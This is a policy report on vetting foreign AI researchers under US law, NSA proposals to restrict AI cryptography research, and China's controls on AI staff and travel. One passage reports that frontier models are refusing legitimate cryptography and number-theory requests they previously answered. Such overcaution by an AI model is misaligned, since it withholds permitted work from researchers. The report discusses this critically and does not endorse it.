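The first, 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, prohibits employers with at least four workers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit. It protects citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. It doesn't cover people on temporary work or student visas, and permanent residents lose its protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The people it protects are nearly the same people whom export law doesn't treat as foreign, so a company can usually obey both laws.

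The second, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prohibits employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors came from. It protects everyone, including workers on visas, and covers hiring, promotions and job assignments. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that a rule against non-citizens is not automatically national-origin discrimination, but can be if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

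| Worker | Protected from citizenship discrimination under § 1324b | Protected from national-origin discrimination under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident | Yes, subject to the deadline for applying for citizenship | Yes |
| Refugee or asylum holder | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer on a work visa | No | Yes |

Suppose an AI company wants only American citizens on the team that handles its weights. If it turns away a green card holder from France, it probably breaks § 1324b. If it turns away a French applicant because she is on a work visa, § 1324b does not protect her, but she might have a claim under 42 U.S.C. § 1981, an 1860s civil rights law that some courts apply to discrimination against non-citizens. If the company accepts her but rejects an equally qualified Chinese engineer on the same type of visa because of his national origin, he has a claim under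 Title VII. So does a Chinese-American citizen if the company asks her, but not her colleagues, about her loyalty.

Both laws have exceptions for national security, but these do not cover requirements that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI sets on its own authority. Section 1324b allows an employer to require citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or when the attorney general finds it essential for doing business with the government. Title VII allows an employer to reject someone who fails a requirement under a federal security programme based on a statute or executive order.

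The Justice Department's case against SpaceX shows how an employer can misjudge these rules. In August 2023 the department accused SpaceX of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, and of refusing to hire them, between September 2018 and May 2022. SpaceX had said that export controls allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department replied that export law treats refugees and asylum holders the same as citizens, so it required no such policy. According to the complaint, SpaceX hired more than 10,000 people in that period, only one of whom had identified himself as an asylum holder in his application.

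No court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. A federal judge in Texas halted the case in November 2023 over how the government had appointed the administrative judge assigned to it, and the Justice Department moved to drop it in February 2025. The current administration may be less inclined to bring a similar case, but § 1324b has not changed, and rejected applicants can file complaints themselves. SpaceX now owns xAI, so it has to apply these rules to AI researchers.

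State law adds further obstacles. If a company in California pays an outside investigator to look into a worker's character or background, the state's law on investigative reports requires the company to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the worker ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. His objection is reasonable when the file contains intelligence about a spy service's methods, but the right to a copy also helps innocent applicants discover mistakes, such as being confused with someone else.

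### Matching the check to the job

In July 2026, after the Commerce Department had briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two models, Khawam and Schnabel proposed a way for foreign researchers to keep working under closer checks. Their proposal starts from the technology control plan, a document that defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology. BIS expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

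An AI company would have to adapt the information-security part, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file, for instance when an employee asks an unreleased version how to build a weapon component. Logging who opened a file, as an aerospace firm can do with an engine blueprint, would not capture this. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want companies to log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. The logs would deter misuse and help a company report its own violations.

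The personnel checks would depend on how much harm an employee could do:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government watch lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous knowledge about hacking or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, would go through a review of their foreign contacts.
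- The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company would adapt the guidelines the government uses to decide on security clearances, which weigh factors such as foreign influence and money troubles.

The middle check is based on the arms-export regulations, which let foreign companies give certain employees access to American defence technology if the company screens them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. Nationality alone does not disqualify an employee. Such contacts include regular travel to one of these countries, continuing contact with its agents or citizens, and business or financial ties there.

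Khawam and Schnabel accept that this would not settle every case. Some jobs would still need an export licence, and the exceptions for citizens of partner countries do not cover China, the largest source of foreign-trained researchers. The arms-export rules are stricter, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese citizens. A company might have to keep its Chinese employees away from tests that try to draw weapons information out of a model, even if it let them use the model for everything else.

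The proposal suits the known cases better than a single check at hiring, because continuous vetting might have uncovered Ding's outside work. It also limits the most intrusive questions to a small number of people. But the contacts test may be less individual than it appears. A Chinese engineer who flies home every New Year and calls her parents each week travels regularly and has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. Unless reviewers can tell family life from recruitment by a spy service, the test will flag many of the people whom a ban on Chinese citizens would exclude. It would also miss an American with no foreign ties who accepts a bribe, so a company would have to vet citizens too for the most sensitive jobs.

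Companies are poorly placed to make such judgments because they can't see the government's intelligence files. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued about a week before the June letter to Anthropic, offers a possible solution. It tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to protect the companies' most advanced models, and one option it lists is help with personnel vetting. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the memorandum was mostly about getting those agencies to adopt AI faster. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. They also suggest that Congress override California's disclosure rules for a narrow set of AI jobs.

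That would avoid Lyons's problem, but it would leave an employee with little way to contest a mistake. A company would be unlikely to ignore an unexplained FBI warning about one of its engineers. The engineer might lose her job without learning why, and the company might not know either. A right of appeal to an official who could see the file would reduce this danger, though appeals would take time.

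### How many innocent people a screen would flag

The size of this problem depends on how rare spies are. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies. It screens everyone with a check that flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of innocent people. These numbers are hypothetical, and a false-positive rate of 5 percent would probably be good for a judgment about someone's loyalty.

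The check flags four of the five spies, but also about 250 of the 4,995 innocent employees (5 percent). A flagged employee therefore has only about a 1.6 percent chance of being a spy.

The company can do better by making the check more accurate or by following it with a deeper investigation of everyone it flags. In the last row of the table, that investigation confirms three of the four spies the check flagged and keeps one in ten of the innocent people it flagged under suspicion.

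| Method | Spies found | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per spy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 5% of innocents flagged | 4 | 1 | About 250 | About 62 |
| One check, 1% of innocents flagged | 4 | 1 | About 50 | About 12 |
| The 5% check, then a deeper investigation | 3 | 2 | About 25 | About 8 |

The second stage helps only if investigators look at new evidence. If the first check flagged people for having family in China and investigators treat the same ties as suspicious, they will confirm the first mistake. The burden would also fall unevenly. If 1,000 of the 5,000 employees had such ties and the first check flagged nobody else, the 250 false alarms would be a quarter of that group.

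Screening fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but it makes each flag more reliable only if spies are more common among the people screened. Suppose the company checks only the 200 employees who can reach the weights. At the original error rates, it wrongly flags about ten people instead of 250. If two of the five spies hold those jobs, the check will on average find 1.6 of them, or about one for every six innocent people flagged. If spies are no more common there than elsewhere, the ratio is still about 62 innocent people to one spy, and the check will usually find no spies. Graded vetting therefore makes most sense if spies seek out the most sensitive jobs. That is plausible, but spies don't always need access to the weights. Ding stole plans for chips and supercomputers, and a spy could put a recording device in a conference room.

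The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, made a similar calculation for lie detectors in 2003. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the evidence supported. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people. Setting it to flag fewer innocent people would reduce that number to about 40, but the test would then catch only two spies.

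Automated screening could process more people, but it does not remove this trade-off. In April 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to use AI to check the Chinese ties of professors whose research it funds, after a watchdog criticised a shortage of staff. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reports experts' warnings that the AI might misinterpret research partnerships and so hide real espionage unless people made the final judgment. Long lists of false alarms can also hide real espionage, because investigators who must clear 250 people in a month will not look carefully at any of them.

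Screening may still be worthwhile. A single theft of weights could cost a company billions of dollars and could not be undone, so 250 false alarms might be acceptable if each led to an extra interview, but would be far too many if each led to a dismissal. A company should decide how to treat the people it flags before it decides how sensitive to make the check.

### Clearances for everyone, or a ban by nationality

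Some people would prefer a simpler rule, such as requiring a government security clearance for everyone who works on frontier models. Investigators with access to intelligence files would then do the vetting, and all companies would follow a single standard. In 2025, War on the Rocks argued more broadly for military-grade security, warning that China might otherwise gain a decisive lead through theft or sabotage.

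A clearance requirement would exclude nearly all non-citizens, including permanent residents whom § 1324b protects, so companies would need a legal basis they don't now have. Clearing people would also be slow. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance procedures could not bring outside AI specialists into government quickly enough for a national-security crisis. Clearing most of the industry would be a far bigger job, and researchers would be idle or working elsewhere while they waited. A clearance also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two lie-detector tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

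The other simple rule is to exclude people by nationality. In January 2026 eleven senators urged the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from America's national laboratories, according to an Epoch Times report relayed in New Kerala's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026). A similar rule at AI companies would be quick and cheap to apply, and it would have kept Ding out of Google. It would not have affected the engineer OpenAI fired unless it also covered Saudi Arabia, and it would not address theft for a domestic competitor.

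| Approach | Who would face the closest checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Graded vetting | People with access to weights, safeguards or dangerous tests | Depends on difficult judgments about contacts and conduct |
| Clearances for all | Everyone working on frontier models | Slow, and excludes nearly all non-citizens |
| Ban by nationality | Nobody, since citizenship alone decides | Excludes many loyal researchers and misses spies of other nationalities |

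A ban might also help China. It would remove some spies and many more loyal researchers, whose most obvious alternative employers are Chinese. Beijing recruits scientists abroad through programmes such as Qiming, and Khawam and Schnabel expect American restrictions to make its offers more attractive. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that when the government denies a scientist a research grant because of her affiliations, she keeps her idea and has a new reason to look for money elsewhere, and that a rare unscrupulous scientist might offer the idea to a hostile government.

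This argument is strongest for researchers whose knowledge is mostly in their heads, because excluding them cannot remove what they already know. It is weaker for someone who has not yet seen an American company's secrets. A company that refuses to hire a new graduate from Beijing loses that person's talent, but China gains no trade secrets. Which effect is larger depends on how many spies there are and how many good researchers would leave, and there are no reliable figures for either.

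### What a president could require

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as its own national-security responsibility, not leave it to the companies as a business decision. Khawam and Schnabel want a smaller change, in which agencies would publish a framework and help companies that ask, but each company would still decide whom to trust.

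One argument for presidential action is that if a company can gain an advantage by vetting less, a common requirement would stop careful companies from losing researchers to careless ones. A requirement would also change companies' legal position, because the exceptions in § 1324b and Title VII cover requirements that the government imposes, including by executive order in some circumstances. Trump's June memorandum only offers vetting help to companies that want it, so a company that rejected a green card holder after a voluntary check could probably not rely on either exception.

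A binding order would give companies better legal protection, but the president would be setting conditions for employment across a private industry. Courts might ask which statute allowed him to do that for companies that handle no classified information. He could more easily attach vetting rules to government contracts, which would cover the largest developers for as long as they wanted the government's business. Under either approach, employees would still need a way to challenge errors. The effect on foreign researchers would depend on whether the checks varied by job or depended only on citizenship.

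## The proposal for security clearances in AI cryptography research

In December 2026 Reuters reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was considering a clearance requirement for AI research into weaknesses in encryption. The requirement would apply to mathematics that private companies discover, whereas clearances normally protect secrets the government already holds.

### What the models found

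Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most common systems, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. A much faster way to solve this problem would weaken every product that relies on it. Users would have to move to longer keys or a different system, whereas a company can patch a bug in its own software.

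Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said that there was no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer systems designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates they found the weaknesses.

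Other sources offer clues about which algorithms are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common system. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance of 2 December still accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, which would be odd if RSA had been broken. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Elliptic curves seem the most likely candidate, though neither the government nor the two companies have confirmed it.

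On 30 November Anthropic published another discovery, a set of attacks on lattice cryptography, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the government. Lattice cryptography is the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. One attack halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital-signature scheme under review at NIST, CyberScoop reported. HAWK was still a candidate, so publication endangered few users, if any, whereas the withheld findings concern systems that people already depend on.

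Britain learned of the withheld discovery through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The United States and Britain thus shared this intelligence within months of the White House asking developers to hold models back from Britain's AI testers.

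### What is in effect and what is under discussion

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, is the main account of the NSA's plans and relies on two anonymous sources. The agency has shared proposed rules with AI companies but has not published them.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the findings and methods | In effect | The companies' joint statement |
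| Limits on customers' use of models to break encryption | In effect at Anthropic; OpenAI is adding safeguards | Company announcements |
| Pause in research at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Reportedly in effect at the NSA's request | Anonymous sources |
| Clearances for people doing sensitive AI cryptography work | Under discussion | Anonymous sources |
| First look for the NSA at significant findings | Under discussion | Anonymous sources |

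According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic paused its work in October and Google's work stopped in November. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The request may also have been narrower than a complete stop. *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, a 2026 essay by the cryptographer Paul Grubbs, cites a Financial Times report that the NSA wanted further work confined to small teams cooperating with it.

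On 8 December the agency pushed back against the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*). It described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. An agency can ask for a pause in one field without wanting to slow AI in general, so its statement does not contradict the reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it.

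Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. A compulsory clearance would face a legal obstacle because President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it. A proof that Google's staff find on Google's computers would not ordinarily qualify. The NSA could offer Google a classified research contract that required clearances. If Google declined, the government would probably need a new law or another existing power to require them, such as the export controls it used against two Anthropic models in June.

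Suppose a French mathematician on a work visa, employed under such a contract, uses a model to find a faster attack on a widely used encryption system. Her company shows the result to the NSA, which classifies it. Her American colleagues can get clearances and continue the work, but she can't. The limited authorization open to some foreigners would probably not cover a code-breaking result, so she would be forbidden to read her own work. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers face this prospect.

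### Four precedents

The American government has tried several ways of controlling research outside its own laboratories.

| Precedent | How it worked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| "Born secret" rule for nuclear information, 1946 | The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, whoever produces it | Still in force; the Supreme Court has never ruled on it |
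| Secrecy orders on cryptography inventions, 1978 | The Patent Office forbade applicants to disclose their inventions | The government withdrew the two best-known orders within months; the law remains |
| Voluntary review of cryptography papers, early 1980s | Authors could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could request changes | Fell out of use without becoming compulsory |
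| Export controls on encryption, challenged in *Bernstein v. United States* | Publishing encryption software where foreigners could get it required a licence | The government relaxed the rules in 2000; a court dismissed the remaining case in 2003 |

The nuclear rule comes closest to what a compulsory clearance system would need, because it covers private work done without a government contract. Its main test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

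The government issued the 1978 orders under the Invention Secrecy Act, which punishes disclosure with up to two years in prison. One order covered a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and another covered a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors. Davida's university protested, and the government lifted his order in about two months. The law applied to both inventions because their inventors had sought patents. It did not cover a mathematician who published a proof without seeking a patent, and it would not cover an AI company that kept its cryptographic attack secret.

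After that dispute, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, sought a compromise with universities. In 1981 a study group recommended voluntary review, though Davida dissented. This is the closest parallel to the reported pause, since in both cases the agency made a request with no published legal penalty for refusing. But a professor in 1981 could ignore the NSA with little consequence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose, because they have government contracts, foreign customers or both, and they saw what happened to Anthropic in February and June.

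Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. He sued in 1995. A federal district judge held that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeal panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not provide adequate court review. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, although another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

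The three cryptography precedents mostly concerned making codes, while the present proposal concerns breaking them. Publishing Bernstein's program would have helped users protect themselves, but publishing a practical attack on a system that banks still use would expose the system's users before they could respond. The government therefore has a better reason for secrecy now than it had in the 1990s.

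### How long could a discovery stay secret?

Two older discoveries give some idea of how long a cryptographic discovery can stay secret. In 1974 researchers at IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept quiet after consulting the NSA. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990, so the secret lasted about 16 years. But Clifford Cocks of Britain's GCHQ invented what is now called RSA in 1973, and three researchers at MIT reinvented it within four years.

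In the 1970s few people outside intelligence agencies worked on such problems. Now a rival may only need a similar model and the idea of asking it the right question. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. On that estimate, a Chinese model could make the same discovery in January that an American model made in October. It might take longer, because a search can fail or start in the wrong place, but everyone now knows from the NSA's public warning that there is something to find.

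A government with a nuclear bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and fairly hard to hide. An attack on encryption needs only computers, though perhaps a great many. If VandeHei's sources are right about the computing power required, controls on advanced chips might delay an attacker who already knew the method. Those controls would not provide this second barrier if the attack needed little computing power.

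### Mathematics and free speech

Under the First Amendment, courts very rarely allow a "prior restraint", a government order that stops publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that such an order would be justified only if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought a hydrogen-bomb article might meet that test.

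An attack that broke the encryption protecting the world's bank transfers might also meet that standard. But the government would have to explain its statement of 2 December, which said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials presumably wanted to prevent panic, though a researcher's lawyer would cite the statement against the government.

A mathematician who checks a proof and writes a paper about it is speaking, so it should not matter much that a model found the result. Whether the model's output is itself protected speech is unsettled. The government has a stronger argument for limiting what a commercial model will do for customers, because it can describe that as regulating a product, but even this argument is uncertain if the product's function is to write mathematics.

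Clearances would avoid much of the problem by getting researchers to consent. Clearance holders sign a non-disclosure agreement, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. A company may also keep its own discoveries secret or forbid its staff to publish them. But the Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that the government cannot coerce private parties into suppressing speech on its behalf. Whether that ruling applies here depends on how the NSA asked for the pause, and the correspondence is not public.

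### What restriction would buy

The case for restriction is that replacing encryption takes years. Under an order Trump signed in June, federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. Their most important systems must use the new methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadline forward to the first half of 2027.

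If a rival finds the same weaknesses early in 2027, secrecy will have helped the companies that switch fastest but done little for a government department that finishes in 2031. Secrecy would have to last four more years to cover the first American and British deadlines. IBM's secrecy lasted much longer than that, but a 90-day lead makes that unlikely to happen again. Delay also can't fully protect past messages. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a delay can at most make those messages less useful by the time someone reads them.

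A delay of a few months may still be useful. Whitehouse expects the discovery to stay within reach of states but not criminals, and publishing the method could change that. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the American work, according to VandeHei, and a pause would leave less to steal. These are good reasons to withhold a working attack and limit who sees it, but weaker reasons to stop looking for other attacks.

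### What restriction would cost

Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding flaws would leave Americans more exposed. The argument is especially strong for the new standards. Everyone is being urged to adopt them, several are based on lattices, and Anthropic said its November results lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice systems. Anthropic's attack on HAWK came early enough for NIST to take it into account. A pause that covered lattices would delay the discovery of any similar flaw until after banks and governments had finished a costly migration.

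On or just before 8 December, Anthropic prohibited customers from using Claude to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, including the post-quantum replacements. The limits apply even to customers in its verification programme for security professionals. Anthropic expects them to affect less than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models but concedes that they may block legitimate work on designing cryptography and on number theory. The percentage is not very reassuring, since hardly any sessions involve cryptography. Grubbs reports that frontier models are refusing requests from colleagues that they would have answered weeks earlier.

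Letting the NSA see weaknesses first would create a conflict of interest, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks other people's. It could exploit a weakness for months before letting anyone repair it. Castro notes that the agency influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST withdrew after the Snowden leaks of 2013. The agency's recent conduct is more encouraging. VandeHei reports that it issued its December warning sooner than even the companies expected.

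Restrictions would also fall heavily on foreigners, who do much of the best work in this field. European researchers helped design the main post-quantum standards, and a citizenship rule could stop some of them from using the strongest American models to check their own designs. The government made a similar mistake in 1987, when the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an identification method that three Israeli researchers had already presented in public. Officials soon withdrew the order.

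Grubbs expects some American cryptographers to leave for Europe and many foreign students not to come. It is too early for figures to confirm this, and his essay openly argues against the restrictions. Still, a cryptographer whose employer might bar her from her own results has an unusually direct reason to work elsewhere. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research anyway.

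Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has suggested going further than the reported clearances. According to Grubbs, he said on 8 December that the government might reserve some dangerous AI abilities, including code-breaking, for its own institutions and national laboratories. That would make theft harder, but the companies that run most of the internet's encryption would then depend on the government to tell them which encryption had been broken.

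A narrower rule would delay publication of working attacks on widely used systems for a fixed number of months, give the affected companies the details in confidence, and let research continue. The NSA could still see findings first, but the deadline would limit how long it could keep a weakness for its own use. The reported pause has no such deadline, and Anthropic's has already lasted nearly two months.

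## China's controls on its own developers and researchers

Since 2023, Chinese companies, unlike their American competitors, have needed official approval to offer a chatbot to the public. In 2026 the Chinese government extended its control over which AI researchers may travel and which AI technology may leave the country.

### How a public service gets approved

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as nearly any general chatbot could, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures exempt models that a company or university develops and uses without offering them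 to the public. Chinese developers, like American ones, can therefore use a new model internally for months before officials examine it.

The company first tests itself. The national cybersecurity standards committee published instructions for these tests in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or split the country. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

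The company must reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful. It must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing every question about China.

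The company then submits its results, question bank and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office, which can test the service before passing the file to Beijing. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported, citing people who knew the process, that officials were asking models batches of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping.

The CAC publishes the names of approved services. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 had completed the filing, according to the regulator's latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had registered with local offices through a simpler process, open to products that call a model someone else has already filed. On 30 June the totals were 988 and 598, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). New filings have held steady at about 60 a month, while registrations rose from 68 in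 May and June to 224 in September and October. These figures count services rather than frontier models, of which China has far fewer.

The CAC continues to scrutinize developers after approval. In September it was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two leading developers, had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

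### Travel permits and passports

The evidence for controls on AI staff ranges from a published regulation to single reports from anonymous sources.

| Reported control | Source | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States, early 2025 | The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources | Plausible, but no official text |
| DeepSeek's parent company holding some employees' passports, March 2025 | The Information, citing anonymous sources | One outlet; no government order has surfaced |
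| Travel approval for top AI staff at private companies, 2026 | Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources | Repeated reports, all from one agency |
| Travel approval for some executives' families, September 2026 | Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources | Same agency; two sources said officials had told several specialists |
| Exit bans to protect industrial or technological security | Regulation in force since 15 September 2026 | Certain as law; its use against AI staff is unknown |

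People could still travel against the 2025 advice, but they had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. According to the Journal, officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The passport report concerned research staff at DeepSeek, whose parent is the hedge fund High-Flyer. An employer that holds passports may be acting on official instructions or protecting its own secrets, and it is unclear from the report which applies.

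By 2026, some people in China's AI industry needed approval to travel abroad. According to InternetUA's account of Bloomberg's reporting, the authorities had restricted foreign travel by leading specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. In September, officials began telling some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. iNews24's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026) notes that China had long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies. Private-sector engineers now face similar treatment.

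The September regulation is the best documented. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the regulation allows exit bans on citizens whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry is among the bodies that can request or impose a ban. RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, relaying the Japanese news agency Kyodo, says the regulation is aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign firms. Kyodo also said it was unclear how officials would enforce the regulation.

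These controls may keep established researchers in China but encourage younger ones to leave. Researchers who want an international career have a reason to go before they become important enough to need permission, a choice Bloomberg also anticipated.

### Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In spring 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), reincorporating there let the company get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

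Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In January China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with the laws on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

In March the Financial Times reported that officials had summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and told them not to leave China during the review. The report relied on anonymous sources, and no published order confirms it. In late April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency that also runs security reviews of foreign investment, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

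By then Meta had owned Manus for four months. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Meta had separated the two companies' data and that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the business back. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It gave affected users until 23 August to save their work before it deleted data they had created since Meta's purchase, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

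Manus's founders had regained control of the company by September, but it was still unclear who would own it. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make Tencent, the Chinese internet company, Manus's largest shareholder.

The company had moved to Singapore, so China's legal authority over its sale to Meta was open to dispute, but China still had considerable practical power over the deal. The founders were Chinese citizens, their technology came from China, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. If the March report is right, two of the people Meta most needed could not leave China.

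### Why restrict people and publish models?

China's limits on engineers' travel can protect valuable knowledge even when their employers release their best models to the public, because the weights reveal less than the engineers know. Someone who downloads the weights does not get the training data, the results of failed experiments or the skill of keeping thousands of chips working together, and would need all of these to build the next model. A competitor that hires one of the engineers gets much of that knowledge.

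Publishing weights also benefits China. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases spread Chinese technology, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American models. They also suit companies that have too few advanced chips to serve customers while training new models, because users run the models on their own computers.

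Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will end open releases because dissidents could use the models. Dissidents would still have to pass identity checks on closely watched platforms to reach a large audience in China, and the best models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. In July an American and British assessment rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind, which may help explain why officials had not yet intervened, but that reason weakens with each new model. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who warned the same month that rapid progress could soon bring a change in regulation.

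Openness also let the American and British testers study Moonshot's Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot or Beijing.

### Did China limit open releases in 2026?

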